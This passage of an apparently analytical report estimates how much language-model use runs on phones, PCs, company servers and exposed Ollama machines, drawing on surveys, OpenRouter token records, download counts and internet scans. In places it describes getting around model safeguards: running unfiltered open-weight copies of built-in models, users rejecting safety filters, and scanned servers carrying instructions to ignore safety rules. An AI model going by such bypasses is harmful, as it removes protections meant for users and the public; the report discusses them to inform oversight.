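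Microsoft designed Phi Silica for the neural processing units of Copilot+ PCs and has since extended it to other PCs with Nvidia cards. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Tests Phi Silica for Windows AI on Nvidia GPUs* (2026) lists an RTX 30-series card with 6 GB of memory as the minimum. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a 14-billion-parameter model meant to manage files and use tools without a cloud service. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 7 GB, compared with about 2 GB for the largest dense models in the table.

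### From a message to a hard question

Suppose the owner of an iPhone 17 Pro receives a long message about a family holiday. The operating system passes the text to the local model, which writes a short summary without sending anything off the phone. The owner then asks Siri to compare the hotels in the message, check the dates against the calendar and plan the trip.

Apple uses its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and for tasks that involve several tools. This model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, inside a system that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and Google Cloud describe the main parts of the hand-over:

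1. The server sends the phone a signed record of the software it is running. The phone accepts only software that Apple has approved.
2. The phone encrypts the request so that only this server can open it.
3. The server decrypts the request inside a protected part of its hardware and runs the model.
4. The server encrypts the answer and sends it back.

Older phones rely on servers for more AI features. T3's *While iOS 27 will run on older iPhones* reports that many features run locally on an iPhone 17 Pro but go through Private Cloud Compute on lesser iPhones. The same request can therefore count as local or cloud use depending on the phone's age.

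The owner can also choose to send a question to ChatGPT through an extension that Apple offers, in which case OpenAI receives the text. On Windows, each app's developer decides whether to send requests to a cloud model and can pick any company's service. Microsoft suggests that developers offer a cloud model as a fallback, with the user's consent.

### What Apple can see on its private servers

Apple sets five requirements for Private Cloud Compute:

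- *Stateless computation*: the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- *Enforceable guarantees*: the privacy protections are built into the hardware and software, so they do not depend on staff following a policy.
- *No privileged runtime access*: administrators have no special way into a running server.
- *Non-targetability*: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
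- *Verifiable transparency*: outside researchers can inspect the software that the servers run.

If the system works as designed, neither Apple nor Google can read the hotel question or the answer. The operators can still measure how busy the servers are. Apple limits daily use of features that rely on its servers and plans to charge for higher limits, so something has to count each user's requests. The phone could do this, or the servers could do it without learning who the user is.

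Users still have to trust Apple to some extent, because it decides which software the phones accept. It could approve software that records requests, but it promises to publish every version, which would give researchers a chance to notice. Apple said in June that the servers at Google would get the full set of protections only gradually over the summer.

As the company serving the model, Apple can run automatic filters alongside it, limit use or withdraw the service. Unlike the operator of an ordinary chatbot, Apple cannot search past conversations for a pattern of abuse or pass a suspicious one to an investigator.

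### Able, switched on and used

Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices. That is under 5% of the roughly 3 billion Android devices in use.

By an estimate from sales, about 470 million iPhones can run Apple's built-in models. Apple sells around 230 million iPhones a year, and the estimate assumes that three quarters of those sold since September 2024 can run these models and that Apple sold 90 million of the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max in the year before that. The total would be a little over a third of the 1.3 billion active iPhones that Live in the Future estimates.

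| Group | Devices able to run a built-in model | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android devices | Over 140 million | Google's count, April 2026 |
| iPhones | About 470 million | Estimate above |
| Macs | About 120 million | 20 million sold a year since late 2020 |
| Computers with Chrome | About 300 million | 1.5 billion computers, 60% with Chrome, a third of those powerful enough |

The last two rows are guesses, and a Mac with Chrome is counted in both. The total is probably between 600 million and 1.2 billion devices, far more than can run a 30-billion-parameter model.

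Some devices can run a model but don't have the feature switched on. Mainland China has about 18% of the world's active iPhones, which suggests that over 80 million of the eligible ones are there. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, did not work on them until a test version opened in November 2026. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that the general release is due in December 2026. Elsewhere the features arrive automatically with a software update, so most eligible phones probably have them, unless the owner has turned them off, has no free storage or uses an unsupported language.

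A phone that summarises every batch of notifications can run dozens of requests a day without its owner asking for anything, while another phone with the same settings may run almost none. A summary that involves 200 tokens and 3 billion active parameters takes about 1/480 of the computation of a 9,000-token request to Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in the batching example. Built-in models could therefore account for a large share of all requests but a negligible share of computation.

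### How far behind the frontier the built-in models are

Gemini Nano 4 is probably well over a year behind frontier models. Its two versions correspond to the smallest Gemma 4 models, which Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) identifies as E2B and E4B. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 only matched GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and GPT-5 came out 16 months ago. E4B has about an eighth as many parameters and is almost certainly weaker, so the lag is at least 16 months.

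Apple's previous 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with Qwen3-4B, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and Qwen3-4B answered only 38% of simple questions correctly in the Stanford test on an iPhone. Apple compares the new version only with the old one. Its graders preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. If the rest were ties and each tie counts as half a win, the new model's win rate *p* is 61%. Chess-style ratings like those of LM Arena convert a win rate into points:

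$$\text{rating gap} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is a gain of about 80 points in roughly a year, the same as frontier models were gaining annually on LM Arena in 2025. Apple used its own graders and prompts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the built-in model is catching up.

Apple's main server model improved much more. Graders preferred it on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%, a gain of about 220 points. The quality gap between answers produced on an iPhone and those produced on a server has therefore probably grown, as has the incentive to send hard questions to a server.

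### What the platform company controls

A platform company cannot read the requests that its built-in model handles on the device, but it keeps control of the model itself.

The company that supplies the built-in model chooses which model most apps will use. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* points out that a phone has little room for several models, so an app maker has good reason to use the one already there. The company can also restrict where its model runs. adsm-dev's *You can finally use the new Prompt API* found that versions of Chrome built from the browser's public code cannot download Gemini Nano. Windows has a category of "Limited Access Features" that apps can use only with special authorisation, and Microsoft's documentation for Phi Silica mentions this category.

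Safeguards are partly the app maker's responsibility. Apple trains separate guardrail models for different languages. Microsoft supplies a filter for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and lets each developer set its strictness. It acknowledges that users may get around the filter. None of these categories covers malware or weapons, though a model with about 3 billion parameters offers little help with either.

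Companies can change a built-in model after the device is sold. Microsoft updates Phi Silica as a component of Windows. On Android, a system app called AICore runs and updates Gemini Nano, and jetstream.blog's *What Is Android AICore (Gemini Nano)?* reports that AICore keeps the old version for up to three days after an update. Microsoft advises app makers to include a way to turn the model off quickly if a safety problem appears, and to monitor how often the filter is triggered. Those counts could reveal a wave of misuse without anyone reading a prompt. A device that stays offline would not receive updates or the command to turn the model off.

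Governments can regulate on-device AI through the platform company, as China has done with Apple. China's internet regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, about 22 months after the launch elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. Apple also needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on iPhones, as *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports. The Chinese version leaves out the new Siri and limits text generation. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) described a plan for on-device Alibaba software to censor the output of Apple's models. Such software could enforce rules even when no server receives the request.

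### Downloaded models on the same devices

These controls do not cover a model that the user downloads separately. The user can pick a version without safety training and keep it for as long as the device works. On an iPhone, Apple can still reject or remove the app that runs the model. On a Windows PC or a Mac, the user can install llama.cpp or a similar program without an app store.

The phone's memory also does not strictly limit users to models as small as the built-in ones. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that generates text on an iPhone by reading experts from flash as it needs them, with a memory budget of 576 MiB in the tested configuration. The experiment used one phone and did not score answer quality, so it is evidence that the method works but not that it gives better results than a smaller model.

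Controls on a built-in model can do little to stop a determined user. Someone whose phone refuses a request through Gemini Nano 4 can install a program to run Gemma 4, the open-weight model on which it is based, without Google's filters. Microsoft (2026) likewise planned to release Aion 1.0 Instruct, the smaller successor to its current built-in models, openly in July. The platform companies' decisions still shape what hundreds of millions of people get by default.

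## Surveys and traffic records of company and developer use

A count of capable machines doesn't measure how often people run models on them. Survey researchers have asked companies and developers related questions, and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, records its actual traffic. The surveys count organisations and people, so they don't measure token volume. OpenRouter's records count tokens, but only for hosted models.

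### Official statistics

Government statistics give much more detail on whether companies use AI than on where the models run. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses these results, breaks them down by business function and worker task, but not by where the model runs.

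The nearest official figures on where businesses run AI are about where they store data. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,450 businesses, found that among those that handle digital data, 27% store it on their own premises, 31% in a public cloud and 19% in a private cloud. The 27% does not measure on-premises AI, because a company that keeps customer records on an office server can still paste them into ChatGPT. The 29% of these businesses that rely entirely on external data centres have already handed their data to another company, which weakens the usual argument for keeping the model in-house.

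Insurers hold medical and financial records, so they should have strong reasons to run their own models. EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and reports that they rely heavily on outside providers. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), insurers tend to buy standard products for general office work and build their own applications for core processes, using existing third-party or open-source models. An application built in-house can still call a hosted model, so "in-house" in such a survey refers only to who wrote the software.

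### What developers use

The big developer surveys mostly ask about tools. In 2026 the programmers' forum Stack Overflow asked whether people "use AI tools or AI agents" at work, so a yes could mean a hosted chatbot or a model running on a laptop. Our World in Data also warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, asked more than 15,000 professional developers which coding agents they use. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most common, at 39%, and 16% used OpenAI's Codex, according to Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents*. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic and Codex to OpenAI, so a large part of professional coding with AI still passes through these two companies.

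Open-weight models are nevertheless very popular among developers who build AI into their own products. In May 2026, the research company SlashData and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source AI, surveyed 1,494 of these developers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of open-model users ran these models in production (in a finished product or service), compared with 63% for closed models. That works out to about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one.

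The investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed more than 1,000 engineers for *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) and got a lower figure, with 45% using open-weight models. Over 90% of those also used closed models, so fewer than 5% of the engineers relied on open models alone, compared with 29% in SlashData's sample. The samples differ a lot. SlashData's was global, and use of open models was highest in Greater China and East Asia, at 89%. Amplify's largest groups were founders and people who call themselves AI engineers.

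Neither figure measures self-hosting, because a developer can get an open model from a hosting company as easily as a closed one from OpenAI. Amplify also asked whether respondents had built or bought each part of their software. For model serving, 45% had bought and 23% had built, the lowest share for any part. The 23% is a closer measure of self-hosting, but it includes respondents who run models on rented cloud machines.

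DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, asked "Where do you run AI / LLM workloads?" and let respondents tick several answers. Its *AI Engineering & LLMs* gives 47% for managed cloud services, 33% for custom systems in the cloud, 30% for on-premises and 10% for hybrid. It gives no sample size, but these percentages match 14, 10, 9 and 3 people out of 30, and those for other questions also fit groups of about 20 to 35. If there were 30 respondents, the on-premises figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

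### Surveys by companies with something to sell

The remaining surveys of where AI runs come mostly from suppliers. Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) has the clearest wording. In March 2026 the company had researchers ask 200 people who influence decisions about AI systems, "Where do you run inference today?" All worked at organisations in North America or Europe with AI in production. Cloudian (2026), which sells storage for companies' own data centres, paid for a February survey of 203 IT decision-makers. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* reports on research by the analyst firm Omdia and by Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment. Actian (2026), a data software company, commissioned a survey from the research firm BARC.

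| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akamai | Computing close to users | Inference in one cloud region | 46% |
| Akamai | Computing close to users | Inference in several cloud regions | 22% |
| Akamai | Computing close to users | A hybrid of cloud, on-premises and edge | 19% |
| Cloudian | On-premises storage | Have moved AI workloads out of the public cloud | 79% |
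| Schneider Electric | Power and cooling equipment | Choose on-premises AI infrastructure | 55% |
| Actian | Data software | Deploying AI outside the cloud is now more important | 76% |

Akamai's three answers add up to 87%. Even if the remaining 13% all used only their own servers, at most 32% of the organisations would have any on-premises inference. Respondents expected almost no change in the next one to two years, with the hybrid share staying at 19%. This result runs against Akamai's interest in moving customers away from central cloud regions, so it deserves more trust than the others.

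Cloudian's 79% covers companies that have moved any AI workload, so a bank that brings one fraud-detection program back from Amazon's cloud counts as much as one that runs all its models on its own servers. A "workload" can also be training, data storage or an older kind of machine learning that doesn't use a language model. Actian's 76% measures attitudes, not how many respondents acted on them.

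### How half of companies can account for a few percent of tokens

Suppose that 55% of companies really do have on-premises AI. If company *i* uses $T_i$ tokens and runs a fraction $l_i$ of them on its own machines, the survey figure and the token figure are

$$\text{share of companies} = \frac{\text{number of companies with } l_i > 0}{N}, \qquad \text{share of tokens} = \frac{\sum_i l_i T_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

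A company with $l_i$ at 1% raises the survey figure as much as one with $l_i$ at 100%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each company employs 20 programmers. Each programmer's hosted coding agent processes 10 million tokens a day, mostly because it rereads the same files. Together, the agents process 20 billion tokens a day. In 55 of the companies, an on-site server also answers 1,000 questions a day about internal documents, at 5,000 tokens each. These servers process 275 million tokens a day, or 1.4% of the group's total.

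The local share depends heavily on where the programmers' agents run. If just one in ten of the 55 companies moved its coding agents to its own servers, the local share would rise from 1.4% to almost 7%, while the survey figure would stay at 55%. A survey of this kind could miss a large shift.

Spending data also suggest the share is far below half. The research firm IDC put on-premises infrastructure at 15.9% of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 (cited in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, 2026). Some of that money pays for training, and a dollar spent on a private server probably buys fewer tokens than one spent in a large data centre, because private servers process requests in smaller batches and sit idle more often. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises with AI in production said the graphics chips they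 use are idle at least half the time, though this figure covers rented chips as well as their own.

Respondents may also not know the answers. VentureBeat found that 27% of enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, and those enterprises may not know where their models run either.

### What OpenRouter's records show

OpenRouter lets customers use more than 400 models through one account and one address. The customer picks a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that hosts it. The customer pays per token, so OpenRouter records the model, the host, the number of tokens and the price. Three groups of researchers have analysed these records.

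Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of tokens in an average month and brought in over 95% of revenue. The second figure follows from the first, because closed models cost about six times as much per token:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 6}{0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1} = 96\%$$

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens, mainly from the year to November 2025. Most of the researchers work for OpenRouter, and the rest for the investment firm a16z. By the end of the period, open-weight models handled about a third of tokens. Much of their growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

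In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data on 380 trillion tokens to study share prices. Open-weight models account for 48.4% of tokens and 15.3% of spending in their data, which run to April 2026. In a later snapshot from June, on the investor Tunguz's blog, the open-weight share of tokens is 69.1%.

| Analysis | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
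| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagle and Yue, monthly average | 20% | Under 5% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, late 2025 | About 33% | – |
| Borri and colleagues, data to April 2026 | 48% | 15% |
| Tunguz, June 2026 | 69% | – |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Tunguz, for example, counts only traffic from models named in the snapshot. But the rise is too large for differences in method to explain all of it.

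OpenRouter's records probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market, because people who want only Claude or ChatGPT have little reason to go through an intermediary. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handled about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, roughly 2% of a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion.

Hosted open-weight inference is also large outside OpenRouter. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is 1.2 quadrillion a month, which is 12 times OpenRouter's volume in May and about a fifth of May's estimated world total, although the world total had probably grown by August.

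### Why these records do not measure local use

OpenRouter's records include only requests sent to hosting companies' machines, so they omit uses such as running Qwen on a gaming card. Nagle and Yue call a complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" for this reason and say their data cover part of the non-local use. A customer who switches from hosted Qwen to a copy on an office server lowers the open-weight share in these records, despite still using an open-weight model.

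OpenRouter and the host can both read each request. The researchers did not have the text of the requests, but OpenRouter runs a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts to sort them by topic, and it gives a discount to customers who agree to this. The same setup could flag requests for malware. However, Aubakirova and colleagues count more than 60 providers on OpenRouter, and some of them presumably spend much less on monitoring than OpenAI or Anthropic.

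Companies that rent out machines also have records of self-hosted models, but nobody has a comparable log for machines that people own. Runpod, which rents out graphics chips, analysed logs from over 500,000 developers and found that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the model its customers deploy most, according to The New Stack's *Runpod report*.

### A growing stock of work that could move

As the open-weight share rises, more work could leave the serving companies at short notice. A company that uses hosted GLM-5.2 can download the same weights and, if it has machines to run them on, needs to change little more in its software than the address for its requests. A company that uses Claude would have to switch to a different model before it could run its own, then rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests.

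If half of OpenRouter's traffic in May was open-weight, about 50 trillion tokens a month could move this way, and Fireworks' traffic would add over a quadrillion. Most of it would have to go to company servers or rented machines, because the popular hosted models include very large ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

How much of it would actually move is uncertain. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers chose a closed model even though an open one scored higher on benchmarks and cost less. Switching all of these customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving for 2025 is $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have stayed because of habit, switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. The estimate is probably too high, since benchmark scores tend to overstate the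 quality of open models, but it suggests that many customers will not change suppliers even to save a lot of money, and running a server is much more trouble than changing suppliers.

### Why organisations run their own models

Confidentiality is the most commonly cited reason for running models in-house. In Cloudian's survey, 24% of respondents reported documented incidents of employees uploading confidential data to services such as ChatGPT, and half had introduced controls to stop it. An internal chatbot gives staff an alternative to those services. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) also cites predictable costs and data protection law, such as Europe's GDPR and the American health privacy law HIPAA.

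Some organisations also want to depend less on outside suppliers. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) describes companies that want control over which models they use and who can access their data. Governments have similar aims. Canada, for instance, has committed $890 million to a national AI supercomputer, partly to rely less on foreign suppliers, according to *Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026).

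*MITRA* (2026) describes a small deployment at a large physics collaboration, where an assistant searches internal documents and writes answers from what it finds. It runs Mistral-7B, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on the collaboration's own servers. At 4-bit precision the weights take up less than 4 GB, and the servers' Nvidia T4 chips have about 15 GB of memory each. The collaboration hosts the model itself mainly to keep unpublished results private, though the physicists also expected the fees for a hosted service to add up across thousands of members. The model is years behind the frontier, but it mostly has to summarise facts that the search step supplies.

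*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) covers a much more capable system. A company whose coding agent already used Claude tested GLM-5.2, which it chose as the strongest open-weight model available in July, on its own hardware. Quantization let the model run on four chips in one tray of an Nvidia GB200 rack, while the unquantized version would have needed at least eight. Cost was a major consideration, because Claude Opus 4.8 was priced at $25 per million output tokens. The company accepted some loss of quality, since GLM-5.2 scored five points lower than Opus on the Intelligence Index.

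Stripe, a payments company, is often cited as a success story for open models. Carey reports that it cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, a free program for serving models to many users. It handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the graphics chips it had needed before. Stripe must therefore have already been running at least some models on its own or rented chips, and part of the saving came from better software rather than from leaving a hosted service.

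Hospitals have a privacy reason to run their own models, but the cost argument can be weak. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* describes a mid-sized hospital with a range of language-model services. Its $150,000 server, with four Nvidia A100 chips, handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, work that would cost $900,000 a year with OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is 648,000 requests a day, or more than 300 per employee if the hospital has 2,000 staff. The paper also compares GPT-4o, at $10 per million output tokens, with local models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, although a hosted 30-billion-parameter model cost 45 cents per million in 2025. With a realistic load, a hospital would probably pay more for its own server than for the same model from a host, in exchange for privacy.

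*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found that large models run on-premise take about five years to pay for themselves. It recommends them mainly for organisations with very heavy use or strict rules on where data may be kept.

Individuals give some of the same reasons for running their own models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models at home. Its members value privacy and control. Some also object to the safety filters of closed models and prefer to set their own limits, which matters more for oversight. Running models at home can also be cheaper for bulk jobs. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 at the cheapest host. Many members still used closed models when they wanted better or faster results.

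### Moves back to hosted services

Evidence that organisations have stopped running their own models comes mainly from surveys rather than named companies. SlashData and Mozilla asked developers who had stopped using open models what problems they had met. They most often cited infrastructure and computing costs (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and complicated deployment (23%), according to nocode.tech's *79% of developers use open source AI but only 51% ship it*. Few blamed the models' performance. Some of these developers had always used a hosting company, so the figures don't show how many stopped running models on their own servers.

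Security and cost are also the main reasons other organisations give for running models on-premises. A private server keeps data away from a serving company, but its owner must install updates, control access and satisfy auditors without that company's help. Having a large staff doesn't seem to solve these problems. In SlashData's survey, 54% of closed-model users at small businesses had a model in production, compared with 73% at large enterprises. Among open-model users, the difference was much smaller, at 53% and 57%.

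Employees may also resist a weaker model. In *Why locally hosted models are not the answer*, Whitehouse (2026), a technology chief who argues for hosted services, predicts that people used to Claude or ChatGPT will compare a local model unfavourably with them. Whitehouse names no company where this happened, but the prediction is consistent with the behaviour of the forum members who run models at home and still use closed ones for harder work.

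## Downloads and internet scans of self-hosted models

No company logs the requests that go to machines people own, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They count downloads of models and of the programs that run them, and they scan the internet for machines whose owners have left them open to public access.

### llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama

People operate llama.cpp by typing commands, so many prefer a program that adds an easier interface. LM Studio is a desktop app with a chat window for Windows, Mac and Linux. Ollama downloads a model from its online library and starts it with a single command, and other programs can then send requests to the model.

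Lee and colleagues analysed the 7,681 code changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Over that period, contributors expanded the program's model support from one family to 104, and its hardware support from ordinary processors to 17 types. Independent programmers wrote about 65% of the changes at first but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over more of the work. The core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company that runs the main site for sharing models now also employs the people who maintain llama.cpp.

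The study also gives the share of llama.cpp downloads for each maker's hardware.

| Hardware maker | Accepted code changes | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | About 420 | 8.7% |
| Huawei | About 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | Fewer than 130 | 5.5% |
| Intel | About 280 | 4.5% |
| Qualcomm | Fewer than 130 | 0.5% |

These six make up half of the downloads. The other half presumably went to versions for ordinary processors or for graphics chips of any make. Huawei's AI chips are used mostly in servers, so its 6.3% share suggests that some of this "local" software runs in data centres. The percentages exclude people who get llama.cpp as part of Ollama or LM Studio, who are probably most of its users.

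### What a download count measures

The security company Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker Hub, a library of packaged programs used mainly on servers. This figure is a poor measure of how many people use Ollama. A company that starts 50 temporary machines a day, each of which downloads a fresh copy, adds more than 18,000 downloads a year, and the count leaves out anyone who installs Ollama on a laptop from its website. LM Studio does not appear to publish a comparable count.

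The best download figures for models come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there. Their cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million and Meta's Llama models 476 million. In February 2026 alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice the total for the next eight developers combined.

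The sixfold growth in a year is partly due to a change in method. For the period up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the daily figures. For later months, they added raw totals, which still contain any such spikes. Real growth was probably large, but these figures don't show how far below sixfold it was.

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a script makes it. Many software developers run automatic tests after each change to their code, and tests that need a language model usually download a very small one, again and again. This may be why six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of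 the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which leave out duplicates, and describes the public figures as less precise.

Other uses barely show up in download counts. A company can download GLM-5.2 once, copy it to a hundred servers and run it for a year. Ollama's users normally get their models from Ollama's library, and many Chinese users get theirs from ModelScope. Home users of llama.cpp often choose quantized copies uploaded by volunteers, most of which probably fall outside a list of 1,500 main models.

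Developers also rank differently by downloads than by hosted use. Qwen leads by far in downloads on Hugging Face, but in January 2026 DeepSeek had 31% and Xiaomi 27% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to leading open models. Lambert and Brand consider the various measures of use strongly correlated with downloads. This holds for the rise of Chinese models as a group, but much less for individual developers.

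Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with the usual number for its size, and gpt-oss-120b was one of two large models that reached 17 to 20 times that number. It fits on a 128 GB desktop or a single data-centre chip, so local use by people who own one powerful machine may account for part of its popularity.

### The 293-day scan by SentinelLABS and Censys

An internet scanner sends a short request to one address after another and records which replies look like Ollama's. Anyone can then request a list of the models installed on an open Ollama machine, with their sizes and quantization. Scans therefore reveal much more about each machine than download counts do.

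SentinelLABS and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days, mostly in 2025, and found Ollama at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries. A persistent group of about 23,000 addresses produced 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

The number of machines open at any one time was much lower than 175,108, and a rough figure follows from the totals:

$$\frac{7{,}230{,}000\ \text{observations}}{293\ \text{days}} \approx 24{,}700\ \text{observations per day}$$

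If the scanners recorded each open machine about once a day, roughly 25,000 were open on an average day. Machines in the persistent group averaged about 240 observations each over 293 days, which is consistent with that rate.

Many of the remaining addresses are probably not separate machines. Internet providers sometimes give households new addresses, and a rented cloud machine often gets a new one when it restarts, so a single home computer could appear as a dozen machines over ten months.

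Hyperscalers accounted for 32% of the addresses and telecom and residential networks for another 32%, while 16% had no label. The machines at small cloud companies stayed online longer and more often had a model running. Those on telecom and residential networks had more models installed but ran them less. The always-on machines are therefore more likely to be in a commercial cloud than a count of addresses suggests. The addresses' locations also suggest commercial hosting. Virginia, which has an unusual concentration of data centres, had 18% of the American addresses, and Beijing had 30% of the Chinese ones.

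### Models and sizes on open machines

SentinelLABS found that the most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, whether it counted addresses, observations or days online. These labels describe a model's architecture, so other developers' models can appear under them. For instance, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model counts as Llama, and several small versions of DeepSeek-R1 count as Qwen2. When Censys sent test prompts to open machines in September 2025, the most common type of answer, at 9%, named the model as DeepSeek-R1.

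Most of the models were small. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, at 26% of machines, followed closely by those with 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion. Formats with 4 bits per weight made up 72% of all quantizations, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. At 4 bits per weight, even a 14-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Censys measured the size of the models that were running, here grouped into broader bands.

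| Size of running model | Share of running models | Parameters at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 GB | 20.8% | Under 2 billion |
| 1–5 GB | 54.9% | 2–10 billion |
| 5–10 GB | 11.7% | 10–20 billion |
| 10–50 GB | 11.4% | 20–100 billion |
| Over 50 GB | 1.2% | Over 100 billion |

At most one in eight running models was therefore as large as the 30-billion-parameter models that come within a year of the frontier. The true share is lower, because an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits also takes 16 GB. Only 0.07% of the running models were larger than 500 GB.

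SentinelLABS found that 48% of machines listed "tool calling", the ability to use other software. Ollama lists this ability for any model that supports it, whether or not the owner has connected any tools, so the figure is weaker evidence of owners setting up their machines to take actions than SentinelLABS took it to be. SentinelLABS also found 201 machines with standard instructions that tell the model to ignore safety rules. That count is a minimum, because the scan could read only the instructions that machines disclosed, and some users instead install a model whose refusals have been removed.

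These scans are from 2025, before most of the capable small models described earlier came out. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* covers a smaller sample from April 2026, of 254 open machines in the European Union. The three most common models were a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a tiny model with 135 million, and GLM-4.7-Flash, which has about 30 billion. The presence of GLM-4.7-Flash suggests that owners move to larger models as better ones appear. The article also treats 17 models in a format called MXFP4 as evidence of data-centre chips, but gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in this format, runs on Macs and gaming cards.

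The lists of installed models are also an unreliable record of what the owners chose, because anyone who finds an open Ollama machine can add or delete models.

### Why open machines are a poor sample

To get from open machines to all machines that run Ollama, one would have to know how many owners leave theirs open:

$$\text{all machines} = \frac{\text{open machines}}{\text{share left open}}$$

With 25,000 open machines, the total is 2.5 million machines if one owner in a hundred leaves a machine open, and 25 million if one in a thousand does. Nobody has measured what share of owners leave a machine open.

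The share surely also differs between groups of users. By default, Ollama on a laptop refuses outside connections, but the Docker version, which people mostly install on servers, accepts them. This difference probably explains why Cyera describes open access as Ollama's default and SentinelLABS describes the opposite. Together with the protection that home routers give, it also makes scans overrepresent rented servers relative to home computers.

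Most scans cover only IPv4, the older kind of internet address, because the newer IPv6 has far too many addresses to scan. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) looked for AI tools on devices at the edge of IPv6 networks and confirmed only a few. The researchers warn that this does not mean such tools are rare, because their case study covered only one type of device.

Some of the machines that scans find are honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable servers so that security researchers can study attackers. In September 2025, Censys initially found 21,100 machines that appeared to run Ollama, more than half of them in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the machines in that network appeared to run 49 or more services at once, which hardly any real server does. At the German cloud company Hetzner, no machine ran more than 26. Censys removed every machine with more than 45 services,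 which left 10,600.

SentinelLABS doesn't describe a filter of this kind, so decoys may have inflated the hyperscalers' 32%. New decoys keep appearing. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026, *OllamaDrama*) ran four from June to September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. The decoys appeared to offer models such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama but ran none.

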